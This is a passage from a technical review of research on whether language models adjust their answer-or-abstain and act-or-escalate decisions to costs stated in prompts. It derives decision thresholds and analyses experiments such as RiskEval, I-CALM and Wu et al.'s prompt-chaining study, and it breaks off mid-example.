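# Prompting versus fine-tuning for cost-sensitive decisions in language models

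## What does it mean for a model to trade off a stated cost?

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Companies now use these models to make decisions as well as to write, such as whether to flag a comment, approve an application or issue a refund. In most of this work, the model can escalate instead of deciding on its own, which means handing the case to a person or another system. If it was asked a question, it can abstain, which means declining to answer. Whether it should do either depends on how likely it is to be right and on what a mistake would cost. A bad loan may cost the lender the whole sum, while a bad film recommendation does almost no harm.

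There are two broad ways to make a model take such costs into account. A user can write them into the prompt, the text the model receives, without changing the model. Or a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples or rewards in which the costs matter. Comparing these approaches requires a standard for the right decision and some idea of which behaviour would show that a model is weighing the cost at all.

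### The decision threshold

Suppose a model reads a loan application and predicts whether the lender will approve it, which is one of the tasks *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses to study escalation. If the model acts on its prediction, there is no cost when the prediction is right and an error cost when it is wrong. If the model escalates, a loan officer has to spend time on the case, and that cost is the same whether or not the prediction was right.

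Write p for the probability that the prediction is right, and R, the cost ratio, for the cost of acting on a wrong prediction divided by the cost of escalating. Measured in units of one escalation, acting costs R(1 − p) on average and escalating costs 1. Acting is therefore the better choice when

R(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/R.

The decision threshold is 1 − 1/R. Suppose p is 80%. At R = 4, the expected cost of acting is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is less than the cost of escalating, so the model should act. At R = 10, the expected cost of acting is 2.0, so the model should escalate. The application and the prediction are the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because a mistake costs more.

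This derivation assumes that both costs are known and fixed, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list among the limits of their study. It also treats the human's decision as the truth, so escalating can never produce an error, but real loan officers make mistakes. The rule is also only as good as its estimate of p. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. A model that overrates itself by 10 points and applies the correct 90% threshold for R = 10 will act on every case where its true chance of being right is above 80%. Near 80%, the expected cost of acting is about twice the cost of escalating.

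The rule is much older than language models. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) stated its general form for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. Given the cost of each combination of predicted and actual class, a classifier should choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. This can mean acting as if something unlikely were true. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

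An earlier version, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, allows a classifier to reject a case instead of labelling it. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues write the cost of rejection as c, and the classifier should predict a label only if its probability exceeds 1 − c. With the cost of an error set to 1, c is 1/R. They also point out that Chow's rule does not require the exact probability. At c = 0.2, the classifier only has to determine whether p is above 0.8, so estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A model can therefore manage with a rough estimate of its own reliability at a single cost ratio, but it needs a finer one to handle many ratios.

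### The same rule for questions

Most experiments on language models use questions, and score them like an exam with negative marking. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use this form. Answering has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), which is above zero when

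p > λ/(1 + λ).

This threshold is the same as the one for loans, with R = 1 + λ. If we subtract 1 point from every outcome, a right answer loses nothing, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ points. The loan threshold is then 1 − 1/(1 + λ), which equals λ/(1 + λ). The subtraction is valid because, as Elkan notes, adding a constant to all the costs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the best decisions.

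| Cost ratio R | Penalty λ | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 50 | 49 | 98% |

The penalty and the cost ratio (R) are easy to confuse, and the confusion matters at low values. A penalty of 2 points sets the threshold at 67%, while a cost ratio of 2 sets it at 50%. The threshold also changes less as R increases. Raising R from 2 to 4 moves the threshold by 25 percentage points, while raising it from 20 to 50 moves it by 3.

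Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work backwards from the threshold to the penalty. For tests, they propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is above t. (One of their examples pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Other researchers rescale the points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ for a right answer and deducts τ for a wrong one, for a threshold τ. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses a wording in which abstaining earns t, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Anyone maximising the expected score would make the same choices under each of these schemes, so a model whose choices differ between them is responding to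 something other than the incentive.

### From the cost to the action

To follow the rule, a model has to make the prediction, estimate the probability that it is right, read the cost in the prompt, derive the threshold from it, compare the estimate with the threshold, and act on the result. It doesn't have to do this in words or perform each step separately. For example, it can combine deriving the threshold and comparing the estimate with it by checking whether R(1 − p) exceeds 1.

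The separation is useful because a single wrong decision can come from a failure at any of these points. Suppose a model is right on 80% of applications of a certain kind, the prompt sets R at 10, and the model acts when it should have escalated. It may have put its chance of being right at 95%. The sentence about costs may have had no effect on it, or it may have used the number but derived a threshold of 75%, which is too low. It may also have correctly concluded that it should escalate, and acted anyway. All of these failures produce the same action, but they would need quite different remedies.

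Experiments differ in how many of the steps they leave to the model. Wang and colleagues give the model only the penalty, not the threshold. Moon's prompts state the threshold, so the model doesn't have to derive it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's prompts give the model a value for p by stating how often a simple statistical rule was right about similar cases. They can then vary that value to find the accuracy at which the model escalates half the time. This accuracy is the model's implicit threshold, which they can compare with 1 − 1/R.

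When nobody supplies p, researchers have to measure the model's own estimate. They can ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, as Wang and colleagues do, or use the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs, for instance when a second prompt asks whether its earlier answer was correct. Both measures are stand-ins for the model's estimate, and Wang and colleagues concede that a model's decisions may fit some internal probability better than the confidence it states.

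### Reacting to a cost and weighing it

If a model trades off a stated cost, its decisions should change with the size of that cost. A model that escalates more often once the prompt mentions a penalty may be reacting only to the mention, because the word "penalty" might make it cautious regardless of the amount.

Moon's experiment shows that a model can abstain often without responding to the stated threshold. It tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 short factual questions. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. This high rate might have suggested that the models were following the rule, but with the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise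 in that case, since it was already at 93% at the lower threshold. Without the extra line it had plenty of room, yet the higher threshold lowered it by 5.5 points. The largest models may behave differently, but a high abstention rate alone would still not show that they were using the threshold.

A test at one cost ratio therefore can't show that a model trades off a stated cost. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested prompts that state a cost, they used only R = 4, where the threshold is 75%. A model that always escalated below 75%, whatever the prompt said, would get a perfect score on that test, but it would still act at 80% when a mistake cost ten times as much. They trained and tested their fine-tuned model at six ratios between 2 and 50, which is a much stricter test.

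Testing several ratios is still not enough if the cases are badly chosen. Raising R from 4 to 10 raises the threshold from 75% to 90%, so the decision should change only for cases with p in that range. At both ratios, the model should escalate when p is 60% and act when p is 95%, so it is sometimes correct for its decisions not to change with the cost.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models either pick one of the remaining options or abstain. On questions it had reliably solved before the removal, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option about 13% of the time whether the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. The rate varied more with the wording of the instructions. It was 23.5% when they stated only the penalty and 12.8% when they included an instruction to abstain if no listed option was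 valid. This is decent evidence that wording matters, but it is a weak test of whether models weigh costs. With no right option on the list, abstaining was the best reply at every penalty, so a model that recognised this had no reason to change its behaviour.

Moon adds a check on individual questions. If a model declines a question at one threshold, it should also decline it at a stricter one, as long as its estimate of p stays the same. Passing this check proves little, since a model that abstains on every question passes. Repeated failures are hard to reconcile with the rule, unless the stated threshold changed the model's estimates or its decisions are noisy.

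Wang and colleagues use two measures of how well decisions fit the rule. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's choice matches what the rule recommends for its stated confidence. Regret is the expected score, also calculated from stated confidence, that the model loses by departing from the rule. Suppose a model states 80% confidence and answers when λ is 9. Answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 and abstaining scores 0, so the regret is 1 point. Because regret grows with the penalty, Wang and colleagues divide it by 1 + λ. Here that gives 0.1, which equals the gap between the stated 80% and the 90% threshold.

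Models that choose consistently with their stated confidence about equally often can still differ widely in normalised regret. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 and above, GPT-4.1-mini chose consistently 15% of the time and GPT-5-nano 19%, but their normalised regret was 0.06 and 0.37 respectively. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, so its many inconsistent choices were mostly close calls, judged by that confidence. GPT-5-nano kept answering despite an average stated confidence of 51%.

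Neither measure accounts for whether the model's confidence was warranted, so one needs the actual score as well. A model that claimed 99% confidence on every question and answered them all at λ = 9 would have perfect consistency and zero regret, but if it was right half the time, it would lose 4 points per question on average.

### What prompting and training can change

Prompting changes only the input. A prompt can state the cost, offer escalation as an option, or supply p or the threshold. How the model uses this information still depends on its training. A developer can also use prompt chaining, in which one call answers, another estimates confidence and a third decides, with each call's output passed to the next.

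Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Extended thinking is a built-in mode in which a model trained for it reasons at length before answering. Their most obvious use here is in the middle of the sequence, where the model can write down R and p and do the multiplication. They may also change the prediction, and therefore the value of p that the calculation should use. A model that reasons for longer may still leave the cost out of its reasoning.

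Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to reproduce example responses. If the examples contain only decisions, such as "escalate", the model has to learn the steps between the prompt and the decision on its own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead trained on responses that showed these steps by taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by R and comparing the product with 1.

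Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own outputs and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, the model can increase its reward by answering better, judging its chances better or abstaining more, and the reward does not specify which. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed penalty represents only one confidence threshold, λ/(1 + λ). A model trained with λ = 1 should learn to answer when its chance of being correct is above 50%. Because the cost never varies in training, the model is not rewarded for using a cost stated in the prompt.

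Cost-conditioned training supplies that reason by varying the stated cost between examples, and the correct decision with it. Suppose the model would get a question right 70% of the time. With a stated target of 0.5, a mistake loses 1 point, and answering earns 0.4 points on average. With a target of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, and answering loses 2 points on average. To do well under both targets, the model has to use the number in the prompt. It also needs a usable estimate of its chances. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* observes that the scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success.

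SFT can be cost-conditioned too. Moon built training examples in which the target response was an answer if the estimated p exceeded the stated threshold and an abstention otherwise. The only thresholds in those examples were 0.5 and 0.9, so a model could get both right by memorising two phrases and what to do after each. Moon therefore also tested the trained model at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75, which were not in the training examples.

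## Do models change their decisions when the prompt states a penalty?

Cost-conditioned training is only worthwhile if stating the penalty in the prompt is not enough. The simplest test is to change only the penalty in the prompt and count how many questions the model declines. Wang and colleagues ran this experiment, which they call RiskEval, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 9% at the lowest penalty and above 99% at the highest. Yet the models declined about the same share of questions at every penalty.

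### Ten models under rising penalties

The ten models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemma-3n, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode, and the thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. They answered 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam at each penalty, 128 school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K, and all of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

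The prompt described the model as a careful expert test-taker and listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "ABSTAIN". It then asked for the model's best answer and a numeric confidence. Only the penalty changed between runs. One separate model call extracted the answer and confidence, and another marked the answer, so the model under test received no feedback on its performance.

The models' stated confidence changed as little as their abstention rate when the penalty increased. Confidence should stay the same, because a heavier penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right. This result also rules out the explanation that the models kept answering because they became more confident as the penalty increased.

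As with regret, Wang and colleagues divide the average score by 1 + λ so that they can compare results across penalties. For a model that answers every question and is right on a share a of them, this gives

[a − λ(1 − a)] / (1 + λ) = a − λ/(1 + λ),

which is its accuracy minus the decision threshold. At penalties of 10 and above, the threshold is at least 91%, so a model that always answers needs an accuracy in the nineties to break even.

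Wang and colleagues also recalculated the scores as if each model had applied the threshold rule to its stated confidence. The table gives the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The last column is the share of each model's loss that following the rule would eliminate.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that match the rule | Score, own decisions | Score, rule applied | Loss removed |
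|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 | 67% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 | 84% |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 | 80% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.842 | −0.185 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 | 86% |
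| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 | 95% |
| Gemma-3n | 88% | 37% | −0.862 | −0.295 | 66% |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 | 53% |

The rule would have helped every model, and for GPT-5-mini it would have reduced the loss from 0.537 to 0.087. But all ten scores would still be below zero, the score a model gets by abstaining on every question. On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, the best score with the rule was 0.007. Most of the benefit therefore came from answering fewer questions, and little from identifying the ones worth answering.

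Wang and colleagues write that the models almost never abstain, but GPT-5-mini probably abstained on a fair share of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its stated confidence averaged 67% and was off by 58 points on average, which puts its accuracy somewhere near 10%. At that accuracy, it would have scored around −0.85 if it had answered every question, but it scored −0.537. Still, it did not abstain on noticeably more questions as the penalty rose.

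### How much of the failure is overconfidence?

A model that states 90% confidence should keep answering until the penalty λ reaches 9, if that confidence is accurate. If it loses heavily by doing so, the error is overconfidence rather than a failure to account for the penalty.

The last two columns of the table show roughly how much of the loss comes from each of the two errors. Any loss that remains when the rule is applied comes from wrong answers that a model gave with confidence above the threshold, so it reflects overconfidence. Overconfidence accounts for 60% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's loss and nearly half of Qwen3-Next's, but about 1% of the loss for GPT-5-nano, which kept answering despite its low stated confidence.

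The division is less informative for a model like GPT-4.1-mini, whose average stated confidence was almost the same as the 90.9% threshold at λ = 10. Two such models could be equally accurate, but the rule would remove the whole loss for one that habitually writes "90%", because it would abstain, and none of the loss for one that habitually writes "92%", because it would still answer.

Choices matched the rule fairly often at penalties up to 5 and much less often from 10 upwards, which Wang and colleagues describe as a transition into unstable behaviour. The same clustering probably explains this drop. The threshold is 83% at a penalty of 5 and 91% at a penalty of 10, and half of the ten models stated average confidences between those two figures. A model that always answers with 88% confidence agrees with the rule at the lower penalty and disagrees at the higher one, without changing its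 behaviour. This explanation seems more likely because abstention was flat.

The clearest evidence that models fail to use the penalty comes from GPT-5-nano on GPQA Diamond. At penalties of 10 and above, its choices matched the rule on 0.5% of questions. It answered nearly all of them even though its confidence was too low to justify answering at those penalties, and its normalised score was −0.274. Overconfidence can't explain this, because its confidence averaged 68% and was within about 9 points of its actual accuracy.

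On the GSM8K problems, GPT-5-nano's choices matched the rule only 2% of the time at high penalties, yet applying the rule would have slightly lowered its score, from 0.005 to 0.002. The model stated an average confidence of 81% on these problems but got about 97% of them right, so answering was a better choice than its stated confidence implied. Perhaps it was acting on a more accurate internal estimate, but that wouldn't justify its choices on GPQA Diamond, where its answers did lose points.

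### Telling the model to use its confidence

The prompt's wording might explain this result. Its request was for the model's "best answer", and it mentioned abstaining only in the scoring line, which could reasonably be read as an instruction to answer.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried a second version of the prompt. It told the model to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and to respond with "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident enough, to avoid the penalty. Abstention, regret and agreement with the rule followed almost the same curves as before, and stated confidence didn't change.

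They conclude that the models have a deep tendency to answer, which simple prompting can't easily override. Such a tendency is plausible, but the claim about prompting is too strong, because they tried only one extra instruction and still asked for a best answer. Other prompts have greatly changed how often models abstain, including one of the models they tested.

### Paying for "I don't know"

RiskEval always gave 0 points for abstaining, but *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded it. The main experiment asked GPT-5 mini 14,267 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset. The prompt set the score at 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1. A separate system prompt listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

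If the model replied "I don't know", it still had to give its best guess. The guess didn't affect the points, but Zong and colleagues used it to check whether the model had declined the right questions.

They then removed one part of the prompt at a time. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answered.

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% |
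| Without the points | 76% | 43% |
| Without the request for confidence | 25% | 26% |
| Without the five principles | 68% | 42% |

Stating the points reduced coverage from 76% to 56%. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right, so it was declining selectively. When it had to answer every question, its error rate was about 55% with or without the principles, so the prompt improved its choice of which questions to answer but did not change what it knew.

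The model did respond to the prompt, which is useful for anyone who wants fewer false answers from a model they can't retrain. It is less clear that the model was weighing the points. Asking the model for its confidence raised coverage from 25% to 56%, and adding the principles, which don't mention points, lowered it by 12 percentage points. Zong and colleagues also tried the method on four other models. For two of them, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B, adding the principles improved the choice of which questions to decline more than any other single change, including awarding points for abstention.

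GPT-5 mini scored 4,823 points under the full prompt and 3,383 without the principles. Both totals are lower than the 5,707 points it would have scored by replying "I don't know" to every question.

### What the payoffs recommend

To tell whether the amounts matter, we need the decision threshold for this kind of scoring. Let a right answer earn α points, a wrong answer lose β and an abstention earn γ. A model that is right with probability p should answer when

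αp − β(1 − p) > γ, or equivalently p > (β + γ)/(α + β).

With α = 1 and γ = 0, the threshold is the familiar λ/(1 + λ). Zong and colleagues' main prompt sets α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.4, so its threshold is 1.4/2, or 70%.

They varied the points over a wide range. The next table compares the resulting thresholds with GPT-5 mini's coverage. Every prompt in the table asks for a confidence and leaves out the five principles. Where a prompt assigns no points to "I don't know", the threshold treats that answer as worth 0 points.

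| Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | not mentioned | 0% | 88% |
| +1 | −1 | not mentioned | 50% | 85% |
| +1 | 0 | +0.2 | 20% | 77% |
| +1 | 0 | +0.8 | 80% | 74% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.2 | 60% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.8 | 90% | 65% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
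| +1 | −1 | +40 | above 100% | about 43% |

(The two approximate coverages are calculated from the error rates in Zong and colleagues' table of extreme payoffs. That table also prints a coverage of 56% for the +1, −1, +0.4 prompt, but the rest of the row matches the 69% in their full results, so the 56% looks like a misprint.)

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to 99.4%, but GPT-5 mini answered 69% of the questions at both penalties. About 42% of its answers were still wrong at the higher penalty, so under the stated points it would have lost about 29 points per question, whereas never answering would have earned it 0.4. This repeats the RiskEval result on easier questions and with a prompt that gives points for abstaining.

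A reward of 40 for "I don't know" had a much bigger effect, lowering coverage to about 43%. Zong and colleagues conclude that the model is far more sensitive to the abstention reward than to the penalty. This is correct at the extremes, and the comparison is fair because both changes call for almost complete abstention. But 43% is still strange, because the model should never answer under that prompt, however certain it is. An answer can earn at most 1 point, while abstaining earns 40.

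Within an ordinary range, the size of the abstention reward makes little difference either. With a penalty of 1, raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the threshold from 60% to 90% and lowers coverage by 4 points. Introducing a reward of 0.2 moves the threshold only from 50% to 60% but lowers coverage by 16 points. Moon interprets these results to mean that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. The reward of 40 shows that the amount can matter when it is much larger than the other amounts in the prompt.

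Adding a penalty of 1 where there had been none lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage by 5 to 9 points at every abstention reward. That penalty raises the threshold for answering by 40 points when the reward is 0.2, but by only 10 when the reward is 0.8. If the model had been comparing its confidence with the threshold, one would expect the drop in coverage to vary much more across rewards, and not to be largest at a reward of 0.8, as it was. The model also sometimes answered more questions when the threshold was higher. It answered 74% at a threshold of 80% with no penalty, but 69% at a threshold of 60% with one.

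Zong and colleagues also tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, on the same grid. When the penalty was 1, its coverage was between 61% and 62% at every abstention reward. Overconfidence may explain this. The model gave most of its answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, so raising the threshold from 60% to 90% should have changed few of its decisions. Overconfidence is a weaker explanation for GPT-5 mini's small response, because that model's stated confidence was spread more widely.

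### Multiplying all the points

Multiplying all the points in a prompt by the same number doesn't change the best decisions, so a model that weighs the points should not react to it. Zong and colleagues tested this with factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. Without the principles, GPT-5 mini's coverage was 69% at the original scale and 64%, 68% and 67% at the larger ones. They take this as evidence that the model responds to relative rather than absolute payoffs.

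If a model makes the same decisions when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same factor, that is weak evidence that it weighs them, because a model that ignored the amounts would do the same. GPT-5 mini also kept its coverage at 69% when only the penalty became 100 times larger, which greatly changed the relative payoffs. Being unaffected by scale would be stronger evidence in a model that responded to changes in the ratio between payoffs.

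The scaling test gives an idea of how much coverage moves when the digits in a prompt change in a way that shouldn't affect decisions. With the principles included, coverage was 56%, 55%, 51% and 58% across the four versions. Sampling error explains very little of this spread, since there were more than 14,000 questions. So a difference of four or five points between two payoff schemes, such as the one between abstention rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, may have nothing to do with the payoffs.

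### The wording around the number

If the amounts matter so little, models may be responding to what the announcement of payoffs implies. For example, offering points for "I don't know" also implies that it is an acceptable reply. Results from smaller open models fit this explanation.

In Moon's 12 versions, average abstention was 4% when the prompt contained only the question. Adding the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5 raised it to 24%, but stricter thresholds did not raise it further. In the released version of one model, OLMo 3, abstention rose from 12% without a rule to 80% at a threshold of 0.5, then fell to 68% at 0.9. The fall at the stricter threshold suggests that the earlier rise did not come from carefully weighing the odds.

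Moon also worded the threshold of 0.75 in several ways, though the same decisions were optimal under each. The models abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt expressed the threshold as a penalty of 3 points, 35% when it offered 0.75 points for "I don't know", and 10% when it only asked them to answer if they were more than 75% sure. They abstained on 55% when the prompt gave no threshold or points and just asked them to say "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. Under the original wording at 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

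Permission to abstain can also make a model decline too often. Zong and colleagues added an instruction to Llama-3-8B's prompt that allowed it to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, without mentioning points or confidence. The share of PopQA questions it answered fell from 96% to 0.2%.

In Kim and Jung's multiple-choice experiment, the reward for a right answer stayed at 4 points while the penalty for a wrong one rose from 0.5 to 2. By the general formula, the threshold for answering therefore rose only from 11% to 33%. A model that had three options left and assumed one of them was right could have guessed at random without expecting a loss, even at the highest penalty. This is a further reason not to treat the steady rate of wrong choices as evidence that models ignore penalties.

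### Larger and newer models

Some models abstain more when the prompt states higher stakes. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, gave four frontier models a scoring rule with an explicit threshold, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Moon also cites an earlier multiple-choice study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more questions as the penalty grew, but did not consistently make the choices that would have maximised their score.

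This partial response suggests that the flat lines in RiskEval don't hold for language models in general. How much a model responds to the penalty may depend on the model, the format of the questions, and whether the prompt states the threshold or leaves the model to derive it. The experiments differ in all three, so they can't show which one explains the different results.

The experiments also cover a limited range of models. The ten in RiskEval came out between April and December 2025, and those from OpenAI and Google were the smaller, cheaper members of their families. The newest model that Zong and colleagues name is Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, from March 2026, and they ran GPT-5 mini at minimum reasoning effort. (Their appendix gives GPT-5 mini's identifier as "openai/gpt-5.5", which leaves some doubt about which model they used.) Moon's models have between 3 and 32 billion parameters. None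 of these three experiments included a Claude model or a flagship released in 2026. The finding that a larger penalty barely changes the decision is therefore well supported for small and mid-sized models of 2025 that receive the penalty in a single prompt, but these experiments did not test it on the strongest models released since.

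## Does step-by-step reasoning make the stated cost count?

A model that barely reacts to a penalty might use it properly if it wrote out the arithmetic before deciding. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam et al., 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. All the prompts for these questions asked for reasoning, but most of the models almost never calculated with the payoffs unless the decision was made in a separate model call.

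### Four prompts and four payoffs

The six models all date from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They answered 1,273 medical licensing questions from MedQA, 1,531 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and 448 from GPQA, the larger set that contains GPQA Diamond. Every question had four options.

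Declining a question always earned 0 points. The points for a right and a wrong answer were +1 and −8, +1 and −4, +4 and −1, or +8 and −1. A model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the decision threshold, which is 89%, 80%, 20% or 11% for these payoffs, respectively. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should answer every question under the last two payoffs.

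Wu and colleagues compared four methods:

- The baseline prompt asked for reasoning and an answer, without mentioning points or the option of declining.
- The risk-informing prompt added the payoffs, the option to decline and the goal of scoring as high as possible.
- The stepwise prompt also set out three tasks for the model to complete in one response: answer the question with reasons, state a confidence, and decide whether to submit the answer.
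- Prompt chaining gave each of those tasks a separate call, starting with the baseline prompt.

Each score in the table is an average over the six models and three versions of each prompt. A score of 1 means that every answer was right, and a model that declines every question scores 0.

| Method | MedQA, +1/−8 | MMLU, +1/−8 | GPQA, +1/−8 | GPQA, +8/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.619 | −0.412 | −3.661 | 0.410 |
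| Risk-informing | −0.573 | −0.361 | −3.471 | 0.400 |
| Stepwise | −0.600 | −0.389 | −3.434 | 0.392 |
| Chaining | −0.162 | 0.012 | −1.312 | 0.364 |

Stating the payoffs helped very little. On GPQA at +1/−8, it gained 0.19 points per question, as much as the models would have gained by declining about one in 42 questions, all of which they would otherwise have got wrong. Listing the three tasks in one prompt was barely better than stating the payoffs, and was slightly worse on MedQA and MMLU.

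Chaining three calls removed nearly two thirds of the loss on GPQA, but the models still scored −1.312, well below the 0 they would have scored by declining every question. A developer who knew that the questions were this hard and the penalty this heavy could decline them all without calling a model.

The results on easier questions are more favorable to chaining. At +1/−8, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.147 to 0.475 on MedQA and from −0.115 to 0.327 on MMLU. Both improved scores are higher than it would get by answering every question or by declining every question, so GPT-4o was picking out questions worth answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made similar gains.

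When guessing scores better on average than declining, chaining lowers the score because the models still decline some questions. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to decline in these cases. This is sensible, but it means the prompt writer, instead of the model, compares the chance of being right with the threshold.

All four methods included instructions to reason, so the experiment doesn't compare reasoning with deciding immediately. It does show that a model can reason at length about a question, with the payoffs in the same prompt, and still decide almost as if the payoffs weren't there.

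### A gamble without a question

Wu and colleagues suspected that the models could do the arithmetic but failed to when they also had to answer a question and judge their own answer. To isolate the arithmetic, they replaced the question with a gamble. One of four boxes contained a prize, and the model could open a box or walk away, with the same kinds of payoffs as before. They wrote 100 paraphrases of this prompt, with doors, curtains or playing cards in place of boxes, to measure how often each model declined.

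In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost 1 point, so answering could never beat declining. The models declined only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions there, but 93% to 99% of the gambles. Overconfidence is a poor explanation for these answers, because answering has a small expected loss even when a model is 99% sure.

The models still made some mistakes on the gambles. When the payoffs favoured guessing, the ideal rate of declining was zero, and six of the nine measured rates were closer to zero for gambles than for questions.

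Wu and colleagues explain the contrast as a failure of compositional generalisation, meaning that a model has several skills but doesn't combine them in a task that needs them all. The skills here are answering the question, estimating confidence and reasoning about expected value. This explanation fits the results, but the gamble also differs from a question in other ways. It makes the chance of winning obvious, and 25% is so far below the thresholds for heavy penalties that a rough sense of the odds is enough to decline.

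A gamble also doesn't look like an exam question, and models may have a strong habit of answering exam questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that developers select models on tests where a guess never scores worse than an abstention. A habit formed this way could override the payoffs even in a model that can combine the skills.

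In a related comparison, Moon gave models a threshold and the probability that an answer was right. One version included a real question and the model's own earlier answer, while the other referred only to an unspecified quiz question. Moon scored the responses from 0, if the threshold had no effect, to 1, if the model followed it exactly. The 12 small models averaged 0.037 with a real question and 0.182 without one. The three versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, scored about 0.05 or lower with a question and between 0.30 and 0.51 without one.

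The models didn't have to estimate a probability in either version, so the need for an estimate can't explain this gap. Including the real question and answer seems to have made the decisions worse. One reason may be that the models drew on their own assessment of the answer, which the Tulu 3 models weighted about as heavily as the probability in the prompt.

Two larger models that Moon tested, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 (both about 14 billion parameters), fit the failure-to-combine account better. They scored 0.46 and 0.31 with a real question and a supplied probability. But when they judged their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points, although the format left plenty of room for a larger increase. Overconfidence could explain some of this, since both usually reported at least 90% confidence, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3-14B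 abstained on 63% of the questions at the lower threshold.

### What the written reasoning contains

Suppose a chain of calls has produced an answer and a confidence of 95%, and the payoffs are +1 and −8. In one response that Wu and colleagues print, the model then calculated the expected value of answering:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−8) = 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

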